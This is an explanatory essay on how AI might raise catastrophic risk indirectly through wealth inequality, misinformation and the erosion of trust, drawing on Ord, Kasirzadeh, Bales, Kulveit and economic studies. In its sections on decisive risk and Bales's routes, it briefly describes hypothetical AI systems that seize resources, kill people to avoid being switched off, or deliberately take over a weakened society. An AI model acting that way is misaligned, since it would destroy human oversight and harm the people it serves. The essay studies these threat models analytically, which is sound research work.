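# Wealth Inequality and Misinformation from AI as Indirect Causes of Catastrophic Risk

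## How can AI raise the risk of catastrophe indirectly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might make a worldwide disaster more likely by increasing wealth inequality and misinformation, even if no AI system attacks anyone. It could concentrate ownership in a few hands and spread falsehoods widely, until people trust one another and their governments too little to prevent a disaster or recover from it. The immediate cause of the disaster would be something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

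The argument is hard to judge as a whole because it combines claims from economics, political science, psychology and the study of extreme risks, and evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the next.

### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that seriously harms people across the world, even if humanity recovers. Researchers have not agreed on how large it must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports two thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) also uses 10%, though only as a rough reference point. The choice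 of threshold determines which past events count as precedents. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, passes the lower threshold but not the higher one.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, meaning everything that later generations could have achieved. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) popularised much of this vocabulary, described two cases short of extinction in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and nobody can ever escape it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly lists irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, and concludes that a death toll alone cannot measure existential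 severity. For example, humanity could rebuild after losing a billion people, but could permanently lose control of its future in an event that killed very few.

Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" because applying it requires a value judgement about which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts this difficulty but holds that extinction alone is too narrow a concept, since people who study these risks worry at least as much about other outcomes that would be similarly bad.

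A global catastrophe differs from a permanent loss in that humanity can recover from it. Distrust and failing institutions could plausibly affect both the chance that a disaster happens and the chance that the survivors rebuild. But a finding that divided countries handle pandemics badly is, at most, evidence about global catastrophe, and it would take a further argument to show that division also makes permanent loss more likely.

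### Risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, without being the catastrophe itself. Ord, who introduced the concept, calls the opposite a security factor and suggests that better education might be one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applied the concept of a risk factor to AI systems that already existed.

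Ord's standard example of a risk factor is great-power war, which *The Precipice Revisited*, quoting *The Precipice*, defines as war between any of the world's most powerful countries or blocs. Humanity might well survive such a war, but the war, or even the fear of it, pushes states to build more dangerous weapons and makes them less willing to cooperate on anything else. Friction between great powers led to the nuclear build-up of the Cold War without any direct war between them.

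The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much great-power war adds to existential risk in an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He thinks total existential risk would be about a tenth lower if great-power war were ruled out for the next century and the rest of the world stayed the same. Since he puts the total at one in six this century, great-power war accounts for roughly one in 60, or between one and two percentage points. That is far more than he attributes to asteroids, which could destroy humanity directly. These figures are his considered guesses, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check them against.

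Written out, the measure is a subtraction:

*contribution of a factor = probability of catastrophe as things stand − probability of catastrophe with the factor removed*

Distrust and inequality come in degrees and cannot be eliminated entirely, so it helps to compare the risk of catastrophe at a factor's worst plausible level with the risk at its best. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe this century is 3% if social trust is at its worst level and 2% if it is at its best. The risk is then one percentage point higher at the worst level, a relative increase of 50%. One point is also the most that AI could add to the risk through its effect on trust alone. If AI moved trust a fifth of the way from best to worst, and risk rose in proportion, it would add 0.2 points.

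The imaginary button changes only trust, so any difference in outcomes must be caused by that change. In real countries, poverty may both lower trust and make disasters worse, so a correlation between low trust and worse disasters doesn't show that one causes the other. This problem recurs in the evidence on the subject.

Contributions also overlap, as Ord points out, so they need not sum to the total. If inequality did harm only by destroying trust, removing inequality and restoring trust would eliminate some of the same risk, and adding the two figures would count it twice. Increasing something beneficial, such as trust, also does not always reduce risk. A public that completely trusted a reckless government would do little to restrain it, so the safest level of trust may be below the maximum.

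In the same interview, Ord says that indirect arguments tend to be weak when they require two rare disasters to coincide, because the probabilities multiply. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening together. He finds it more promising to look at common, moderate problems that slightly raise a risk that is already large. He suggests that ordinary climate change might burden governments enough to raise the largest risks, such as those from AI or engineered pandemics, by something like a tenth. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10%, so a tenth of that is one percentage point, which is a hundred times the probability of the two disasters coinciding. The argument about inequality and misinformation is most plausible in this modest form, which assumes only that society functions a little worse during a dangerous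 period, not that it collapses first.

Ord also names mass unemployment as a risk factor, which is close to the inequality argument. In the interview with Fitch, he considers that AI could automate intellectual as well as physical labour and leave people little to do. Governments would then struggle to support citizens who no longer earned wages. Thinking of twentieth-century totalitarianism, he wonders what radical policies and new ideologies might follow. He presents this as a possibility and notes that economists disagree about whether automation will create new jobs as it has before.

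The concept of an existential risk factor is easy to misuse, as Ord himself worries. Almost any social problem can be made to look like one if nobody asks how large its effect is, and people are tempted to conclude that the cause they already cared about is the one that will save humanity. It is easy to make this mistake with inequality and misinformation because both are bad for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and those reasons don't strengthen the case that they raise the risk of one.

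### Misuse, accidents and structure

A second set of terms describes how AI causes harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) observed that policy discussion had settled on two categories. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to one person or machine that should have behaved differently.

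Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from accidents and misuse. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the environment in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped start and widen the war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. In such a situation, changing any one person's conduct might not change the risk much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

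Social and economic structures also affect AI. For example, commercial pressure was one cause of a 2018 accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, and that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles.

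Inequality fits the structural category well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement and monopoly among AI's possible structural effects, and both can happen while every system works properly and every company obeys the law. Misinformation is harder to classify. A state that commissions AI-generated fake news reports is misusing AI, and a chatbot that invents a medical fact has malfunctioned. But if people stop believing genuine recordings because they know fakes exist, the harm is structural, and catching individual forgers will not undo it.

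### Trust, institutions and false information

Social cohesion means trust in other people and in institutions, together with willingness to cooperate. These can vary independently, so neighbours may trust one another but despise the government, or trust nobody and obey the government out of fear. A survey that records falling confidence in parliament therefore measures only one component of cohesion, and people's willingness to cooperate may have changed by a different amount.

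Institutional capacity is the ability of governments and other bodies to make decisions, carry them out and secure compliance. A health ministry lacks capacity if its leaders cannot agree on a vaccination plan, if it has no trained staff to carry one out, or if the public does not come to be vaccinated. Cohesion most obviously affects agreement and compliance, while a lack of trained staff may have more to do with budgets.

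Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Usage varies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without meaning to deceive. The broader sense suits a question about social effects, because a false rumour about a vaccine can do the same damage whether its author was lying or mistaken. Intent matters more for remedies, because a correction may satisfy someone who made an honest error but will not stop a propagandist.

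### Measuring inequality

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as wages, rent or dividends. Wealth is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. A young surgeon with large student loans can have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired landlord may have a low income and substantial wealth. AI could affect the two differently. If it replaces workers, it first affects wages, and therefore income. If it makes the shares of a few companies enormously valuable, wealth inequality can jump even if everyone's wages stay the same.

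The most common summary measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It equals the average gap in holdings when each person is paired with everyone, including themselves, divided by twice the average holding. If four people own 1, 1, 1 and 7 units, the average gap is 2.25 and the average holding is 2.5, so the Gini coefficient is 2.25 ÷ 5, or 0.45.

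Four people who own 0, 1, 4 and 5 units also have a Gini coefficient of 0.45, but the richest of them owns 50% of everything, while the richest person in the first group owns 70%. Economists therefore also report top wealth shares, the percentage of all wealth that the richest 1% or 0.1% own. Top shares are more relevant to the worry that a handful of owners could gain political power, because the Gini coefficient can stay level while wealth moves from the comfortable to the very rich. The distribution lower down matters at least as much for the worry that ordinary people feel left behind.

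### The chain from AI to catastrophe

With these terms the argument comes down to four links:

1. AI widens wealth inequality, spreads misinformation, or does both.
2. Inequality or misinformation weakens social cohesion.
3. Weaker cohesion reduces institutional capacity, so that governments prevent fewer hazards and cope worse with the ones that arrive.
4. A global catastrophe, and perhaps an existential one, becomes likelier.

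Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a useful way to think about the last two links. They separate a hazard, the event or process that could do the damage, from vulnerability, the property of a system that determines how much damage a given hazard does. Amplification is the process by which a hazard grows into something much larger than its direct impact, as when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost the world billions of dollars in lost trade. When several crises amplify one another and do more harm together than they would separately, researchers call it a polycrisis. Inequality and misinformation mainly increase vulnerability, although they might also create hazards if internal division led to war.

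Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how the third link might work in a democracy. Recommendation algorithms deepen political polarisation, elected representatives then refuse to compromise, and laws against serious dangers fail to pass. The mechanism is more immediate in a pandemic, because quarantine, masks and mass vaccination depend on the public trusting the authorities enough to comply. They describe these as possible pathways and do not estimate how strong any of them is.

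Covid-19 gives the map some support. Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, but *The Precipice Revisited* reports that it did so for only a few months before the response split along existing national and political lines. He also thinks that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention performed worse than he had expected. One explanation he relays, unrelated to trust, inequality or AI, is that their skills had withered over decades without a test. Polarisation also didn't stop scientists and companies from producing several vaccines within a year, when, by Ord's account, most experts had expected the work to take at least a couple of years.

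Inequality and misinformation can also raise the risk without first eroding public trust or social cohesion. Rich owners might lobby to weaken safety rules, and a false report during a military crisis could mislead a few leaders. Some effects also reinforce their causes. A government that citizens distrust may find it harder to tax large fortunes, which lets inequality grow further. Other effects counteract their causes, as when voters alarmed by concentrated wealth elect a government that redistributes it.

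AI may also lower the same risks by speeding up vaccine research or helping officials detect an outbreak early. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge such benefits but deliberately leave them out of their analysis. So even if every step in the causal chain holds, AI would add to the risk in this way but could still reduce it overall.

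## How do researchers think these harms could lead to catastrophe?

Researchers disagree about how AI's effects on society could lead to catastrophe. A familiar hazard, such as a pandemic, could strike a society too divided to respond. Society could also collapse after many smaller failures, or someone could seize power permanently. In one account, people lose their influence over a society that continues to function.

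### From existing AI to known hazards

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram with arrows from AI systems that existed in 2022 to dangers that researchers already took seriously, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and lasting dictatorship. Most of the arrows pass through the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, or through the information that people rely on.

AI can destabilize relations between states by starting an arms race, which could discourage cooperation much as the fear of great-power war does. A government that fears falling behind a rival may neglect safety and spend money on AI that it could have spent on preventing a pandemic. If the rivalry became military, a nuclear first strike would become more likely.

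Large technology companies can also gain power over governments. In February 2021, when Australia proposed a law that would make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, but the dispute showed how hard it is for a state to regulate a company whose services its citizens use every day. A company with that much leverage could also lobby against laws that reduce serious risks.

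The harms from misinformation begin with advertising. Search engines and social media earn more from it when people stay longer, so their algorithms favour content that holds attention, such as content that makes people angry. Users increasingly see what they already believe and become polarised. Polarised users spread more misinformation, and propagandists exploit the division. In 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns, used Facebook's feed algorithm to gather like-minded people into large groups and gradually made them more receptive to disinformation. Convincing fakes also let guilty people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a problem called the "liar's dividend".

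Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw arrows from social media to pandemics and climate change because both outcomes depend on how millions of people behave. They draw no direct arrow from social media to nuclear weapons, although they say elsewhere that public action can influence the danger of nuclear war.

The diagram supports the argument about misinformation better than the argument about inequality. It does not include unequal wealth between individuals, and the closest item is the power of large companies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge that tension between states matters most, because it affects five of their six sources of risk. Such tension can arise without either unequal wealth or false information. They acknowledge that counting arrows is a speculative way to compare effects, since one strong effect can outweigh five weak ones.

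### Decisive and accumulative risk

The diagram mostly shows one path at a time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers how multiple AI harms might combine, and contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Under the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The usual example is an imaginary AI system, far more capable than any human, whose owners tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes factories, energy and raw materials, and kills people because they might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

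Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how these harms accumulate. Connections can amplify a small disturbance, as they did when one ship blocked the Suez Canal, and the disturbance may push the system past a threshold where it changes abruptly. She thinks the economy, politics and the military are interdependent enough for this to happen, and that some of the links between them form feedback loops. For example, if a government increases surveillance, citizens may resist, and the government may respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democracy further.

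Other researchers have applied the idea to particular harms. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that if most people stop sharing in prosperity, politics may become more polarised, and the effects may compound until they are catastrophic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a trap that AI-generated content could create. As fakes multiply, people need fact-checkers more but trust them less, because they have come to distrust information in general. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to repeated, everyday use of chatbots, though it offers its scenario only as an illustration.

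### An imagined collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the expected new jobs have not appeared in large numbers. Governments cannot fund an adequate basic income, partly because companies resist the necessary taxes. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. AI-made fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a private message from a friend is genuine. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

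In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people riot as services fail. Years of disinformation have made people so suspicious of one another that nobody can restore order. Small errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communication networks become serious under the strain. Governments are too busy with trouble at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

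The story shows how the parts could fit together, but it is not evidence that they would. In the story, distrust plausibly turns a blackout that engineers could repair into a long breakdown of order. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a trusting society, so we cannot tell from the story how much of the damage comes from distrust or inequality.

The weakest step in the argument is from a terrible breakdown to a permanent one. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is a good reason to expect shocks to spread, but not to expect that nobody could rebuild afterwards. Connections can also help with recovery, because a region that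 still has electricity can send fuel and engineers to one that doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for separate evidence on this point, since people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Part of that evidence is the history of societies that collapsed.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales makes a similar case as an argument in three claims, which readers can accept or reject one at a time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from a world much like the present one. He assumes that no single actor dominates it, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and that nobody builds an AI with unlimited ambitions like the paperclip maker's. He then argues as follows:

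1. HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. INTERACTION: these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

For HARMS, Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, dangerous weapons, accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. His argument does not depend on all of them happening, and he is unsure about some. For example, new kinds of work might replace the jobs lost to AI, and he thinks disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

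To illustrate INTERACTION, suppose that a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of harm alone, and a disinformation campaign would do 5. If both happen at once, patients may ignore genuine instructions about where to find treatment, and the total may reach 25. The extra 10 units come from the interaction. Bales thinks AI harms would interact mainly because some of them reduce society's capacity to deal with the others. He describes four ways this could happen.

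Inequality can undermine the social contract, the implicit bargain that leads citizens to accept their government. Here Bales draws on Peter Turchin, who studies political instability, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As a society becomes more unequal, more people try to join the elite to escape relative poverty and gain a share of its power. The many who fail have a reason to overthrow the elite, and they can find support among people whom inequality has alienated. The resulting unrest weakens the state.

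AI harms can also exhaust the people and institutions that respond to them. While officials are stopping cyberattacks, they cannot work on other problems. Covid-19 similarly left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at the pandemic's peaks. A long series of disasters may also discourage people so much that they fail to use the resources they still have.

Elites may do nothing because the harms barely affect them. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and riots matter less to someone who lives in a gated community. Problems may stay unsolved if these people hold much of the power to solve them.

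Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is, because some will believe falsehoods and others will stop trusting reliable sources. If AI is also changing the world very quickly, even careful people will find it hard to stay informed.

Inequality and misinformation both have a clear role in these mechanisms, but some of the mechanisms could counteract others. A breakdown of the social contract might make the elite less indifferent, because unrest that threatened the rich would give them a reason to act. Bales mentions another offsetting effect, that a dramatic AI accident might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully and so prevent other harms. He sets such effects aside to explore cases in which things go badly wrong.

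### Three routes to existential catastrophe

Even a severe loss of capacity is not yet an existential catastrophe. Bales suggests three ways in which one could follow.

A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. Unequal access to AI would make a few people, companies or countries much richer, while automated armies and surveillance would help autocrats control everyone else. Disinformation would make it harder for the public to organise against them. Bales argues that a world under permanent dictatorship, or under a few monopolies, would probably miss out on most of the good that humanity could achieve. Wealth inequality would contribute directly to this kind of catastrophe, which could happen without a pandemic or a war.

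People could also lose control of society without anyone seizing it. Companies and governments that leave decisions to AI may outcompete those that do not, until AI systems make most of the important choices. Many of these systems would serve narrow interests or pursue a measurable target such as economic output, which can rise while people's lives get worse. Few would be able to reverse this, because any group that stopped using AI would fall behind, and a distracted and divided society would struggle even to identify the cause of the problem.

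In the third route, AI systems deliberately take over. Sceptics doubt that an AI would be capable enough to defeat humanity, or motivated enough to try. Bales replies that a society in crisis would be easier to defeat, because its AI systems might already control a great deal and its governments might not recognise the danger or agree on a response. An AI system would then be the immediate cause of the catastrophe, but inequality and disinformation would have made the takeover more likely to succeed.

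Bales suggests in a footnote that lower capacity could also leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes, such as pandemics or nuclear war. He says no more about it, though it is the closest of his suggestions to the four-link chain from AI to distrust to weak institutions to disaster.

Some of the routes need different conditions. A weak government in a divided country would struggle to impose totalitarian rule, so the unrest that Bales describes seems to make permanent dictatorship harder. He answers that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to build a strong one. Both are possible, but each adds a step that needs its own evidence.

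Bales compares his method to the way NASA considers how a mission might fail without trying to prove that it will. He argues only that each of his three claims is plausible enough to take seriously, and all three are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Bales gives no probabilities, but if the first claim had a 50% chance of being true, and each later claim had a 50% chance provided that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all three held would be 12.5%. At 20% each, it would be 0.8%, which would still deserve attention if the outcome were existential.

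### Losing influence without losing cohesion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that does not require distrust, disorder or weak government. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to function. People influence them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. The researchers think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

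In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of total spending, and about 60% of national income pays for labour, so businesses have to attract human customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. States funded mainly by oil revenue give some idea of what happens when this dependence weakens. They rely less on taxing their citizens and can ignore them more.

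AI could make governments far less dependent on their citizens. If machines did nearly all the work, most tax revenue would come from AI companies, and a government would lose little by neglecting everyone else. Automated security forces would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI could also change which ideologies survive. Ideologies that destroy their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human believers.

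These harms need not look like a crisis. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to decide which laws to pass and to explain what the law is. People may be comfortable but have lost the ability to change anything important. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

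Gradual disempowerment therefore does not depend on the middle links of the four-link chain. Human influence could disappear even if citizens kept trusting one another and the government became more capable than ever, so evidence about trust would do little to confirm or refute the argument.

The remedies can conflict as well. If automation makes a few owners extremely rich, the state could tax them and support everyone else, which would reduce inequality and might preserve trust. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens have little leverage over the state when they live on its payments and no longer fund it through taxes. Redistribution would replace an economic problem with a political one that might be harder to solve.

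The argument depends heavily on AI replacing almost all human work and on people losing influence permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to make final decisions or replace a system they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would last, because companies that profit from automation would lobby against them and countries that kept humans in charge might fall behind those that did not. Much therefore depends on whether governments can agree to limit AI together, so distrust between countries could matter even if each country were united at home.

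### Benefits and opposing forces

These arguments concentrate on what could go wrong. Bales notes that AI might also strengthen defences against hackers, help people detect disinformation and increase the capacity of governments, but he leaves these benefits out of his argument, as do Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. This approach is sensible for identifying dangers, but it is a poor way to estimate how large they are because it omits benefits that might offset them.

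Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that in the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback always makes things worse and people just look on as society slides towards disaster. In the past, however, people who lost out from new technology often fought back. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

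Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is happening. If a company dismisses half its staff because of bad management but the public blames AI, the political reaction will be against AI. A widespread expectation of disaster could therefore provoke the action that prevents it. He calls a sufficiently powerful reaction a "social singularity", meaning an abrupt change in society caused by expectations about advanced AI before the technology arrives. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union may cope with job losses better than the United States because it has stronger protections for workers, so a uniform global decline is less likely.

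Some simple arithmetic shows how much the direction of feedback matters. Suppose that an AI harm does 100 units of damage, and that each round of damage causes another round half as large. In one loop that Bales describes, disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more susceptible to disinformation. The total damage is

*100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200*

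Now suppose that each change provokes a response half as large in the opposite direction. The original damage alarms voters, who force through reforms that undo 50 units of it. With less to worry about, they let some of the reforms lapse and 25 units return, which provokes another, smaller reaction. The total is then

*100 − 50 + 25 − 12.5 + … = 100 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67*

The same initial harm ends up three times as large with reinforcing feedback as with opposing feedback. If each round added back 90% of the previous one instead of half, an initial harm of 100 would grow to a total of 1,000, and if each round were as large as the last, the damage would grow without limit. Both kinds of feedback probably operate at once. If reinforcing feedback added back 50% in each round and opposing feedback removed 30%, the net addition would be 20%, and the total would be 125.

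Timing also matters because the accumulative hypothesis involves a threshold. Suppose society collapses if the damage exceeds 180 units. With reinforcing feedback of one half, the damage rises from 100 to 150, then to 175, then to 187.5. Reforms that would have worked in the first or second round come too late after the third.

Jedlička's objection is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh includes riots and resistance to surveillance, and allows for temporary recoveries, although resistance only makes matters worse in her scenario. Kulveit and colleagues explain at length why governments, markets and culture might fail to correct one another, and they expect AI to help states predict and suppress protests. The disagreement is about whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička's examples do not settle this, since he acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived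 effect.

Conflict can also cause harm directly. Jedlička notes that the printing press helped spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the European wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. A violent backlash against AI might limit the technology but still leave a country less able to handle a pandemic. Societies have often corrected their mistakes, but Jedlička warns against taking too much comfort from that record. The people who study it belong to the civilisation that survived, and AI may present a problem that the old methods of correction cannot solve.

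Nobody has measured which kind of feedback would be stronger. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model how these loops change over time and test those models against history and controlled experiments. Researchers also do not yet know which warning signs would show that a society was close to a threshold.

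## Is AI concentrating wealth?

AI has made some people extremely rich since 2023, and it may be adding to much older trends. American workers' share of national income has been falling for decades, and the largest fortunes have grown much faster than ordinary incomes for about as long. There is good evidence that the AI boom has sped up the growth of those fortunes, but much weaker evidence that AI has taken income from workers. Most of the data comes from the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

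### How AI could move money to the top

Labour's share is the percentage of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest is capital's share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. If a company replaces a clerk with software, the clerk's pay becomes profit for the employer or revenue for the software company, so income moves from labour to capital.

This shift raises inequality because capital income is more concentrated than wages. Suppose labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, and the tenth of people with the highest incomes receive 30% of all labour income and 70% of all capital income. Their share of total income is

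*before: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%*

*after: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%*

Each percentage point of total income that moves from labour to capital raises the top tenth's share by 0.4 points, because the top tenth receives 70% of capital income but only 30% of labour income. If everyone's share of capital income matched their share of labour income, the shift would not change how total income is distributed.

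In practice ownership is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house gains little value from a boom in AI profits.

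Wealth can become more concentrated years before AI companies earn much, because their share prices depend on the profits that investors expect. Their owners can become billionaires in the meantime.

Market power could increase the gains to AI companies' shareholders. A company has market power if it can charge well above its costs because customers have few alternatives. The most advanced AI models are so expensive to develop that only a few companies can compete. If those companies sell similar products, competition should push prices down and pass most of the benefit to customers. If one or two have much better products than the rest, more of the benefit will go to their shareholders.

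Many of those shareholders bought shares before the public could. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They think one reason is that companies increasingly depend on secret technology, which small investors cannot easily value. Large investors can pay experts to examine a start-up and buy into it while it is still growing quickly.

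AI could raise or lower wage inequality. It may reduce inequality between occupations if it mostly does the work of highly paid people, and within an occupation if it helps the weakest workers most. In the example above, the top tenth's share of all income would stay at 46% if its share of labour income fell from 30% to 22%. Estimating whether wages could offset capital income to that extent would require an economic model.

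### When wages become more equal and wealth less

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), modelled both effects for the United Kingdom using survey data on 28,588 workers from 2016 to early 2020. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation had the opposite pattern because it mostly replaced routine work that low-paid people did.

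In simplified form, the model sets wages in each occupation as follows:

*wage = share of tasks that people still do × value of the occupation's output ÷ number of workers*

Suppose people do 70% of the tasks in both law and cleaning. Suppose AI then reduces their share in law to 60% and raises the value of output in both occupations by 10%. Lawyers' wages fall by about 6% (0.60 × 1.10 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.94) and cleaners' wages rise by 10%, so the gap between them narrows.

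But AI also increases demand for capital, and in the model the supply of capital does not fully keep up, so owners of capital earn a higher return. The best-paid workers own the most assets and hold more of them in company shares. For those at the very top, the extra capital income more than makes up for their lower wages.

Rockall and colleagues did not know how much AI would raise capital's share of income, so they assumed an increase of 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, the same as in Britain between 1980 and 2014. The table gives their results, with Gini coefficients on a scale from 0 to 100.

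| Scenario | Capital's share | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +5.5 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% |
| AI replaces people at some tasks | +5.5 | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | +5.5 | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% |
| Companies choose how much AI to adopt | +10.2 | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% |

In the third scenario, wage inequality barely falls, because AI helps well-paid workers more than others. A manager may lose some tasks to AI but become more productive at the rest. In the fourth, companies adopt more AI because replacing expensive workers saves more money. Output rises by a fifth, but average wages fall by 0.5%, so nearly all of the gain goes to capital.

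The model shows that wealth inequality can rise even if wage inequality falls, but it is less informative about how large either change will be. Wealth inequality rises by about seven points in each of the first three rows, which suggests that most of the rise comes from the assumed increase in capital's share. The fourth row depends on another assumption, that the cost of adopting AI will fall by 80%, as the price of industrial robots did.

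In another simplification, only 10% of households in the model can invest in capital, so most cannot respond to higher returns by buying shares. The model also leaves out unemployment, changes of occupation, and new kinds of work created by AI. The wage results could be very different if AI left many professionals without a job.

### Novices, experts and missing jobs

Early studies suggested that generative AI would reduce inequality within occupations. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled barely improved. Novices seemed to learn from the assistant what the best agents already knew. In an experiment with professional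 writing tasks, Noy and Zhang (2023) also found that ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most.

These studies measured how well people worked once they had a job, so they can't be used to predict how many people employers will want. If each agent resolves 14% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, 88 agents can do the work of 100. A company might then hire fewer novices, even though novices benefit most from the tool. The studies also used much weaker AI than companies have now, and a system that can complete a whole task may no longer need a novice to supervise it.

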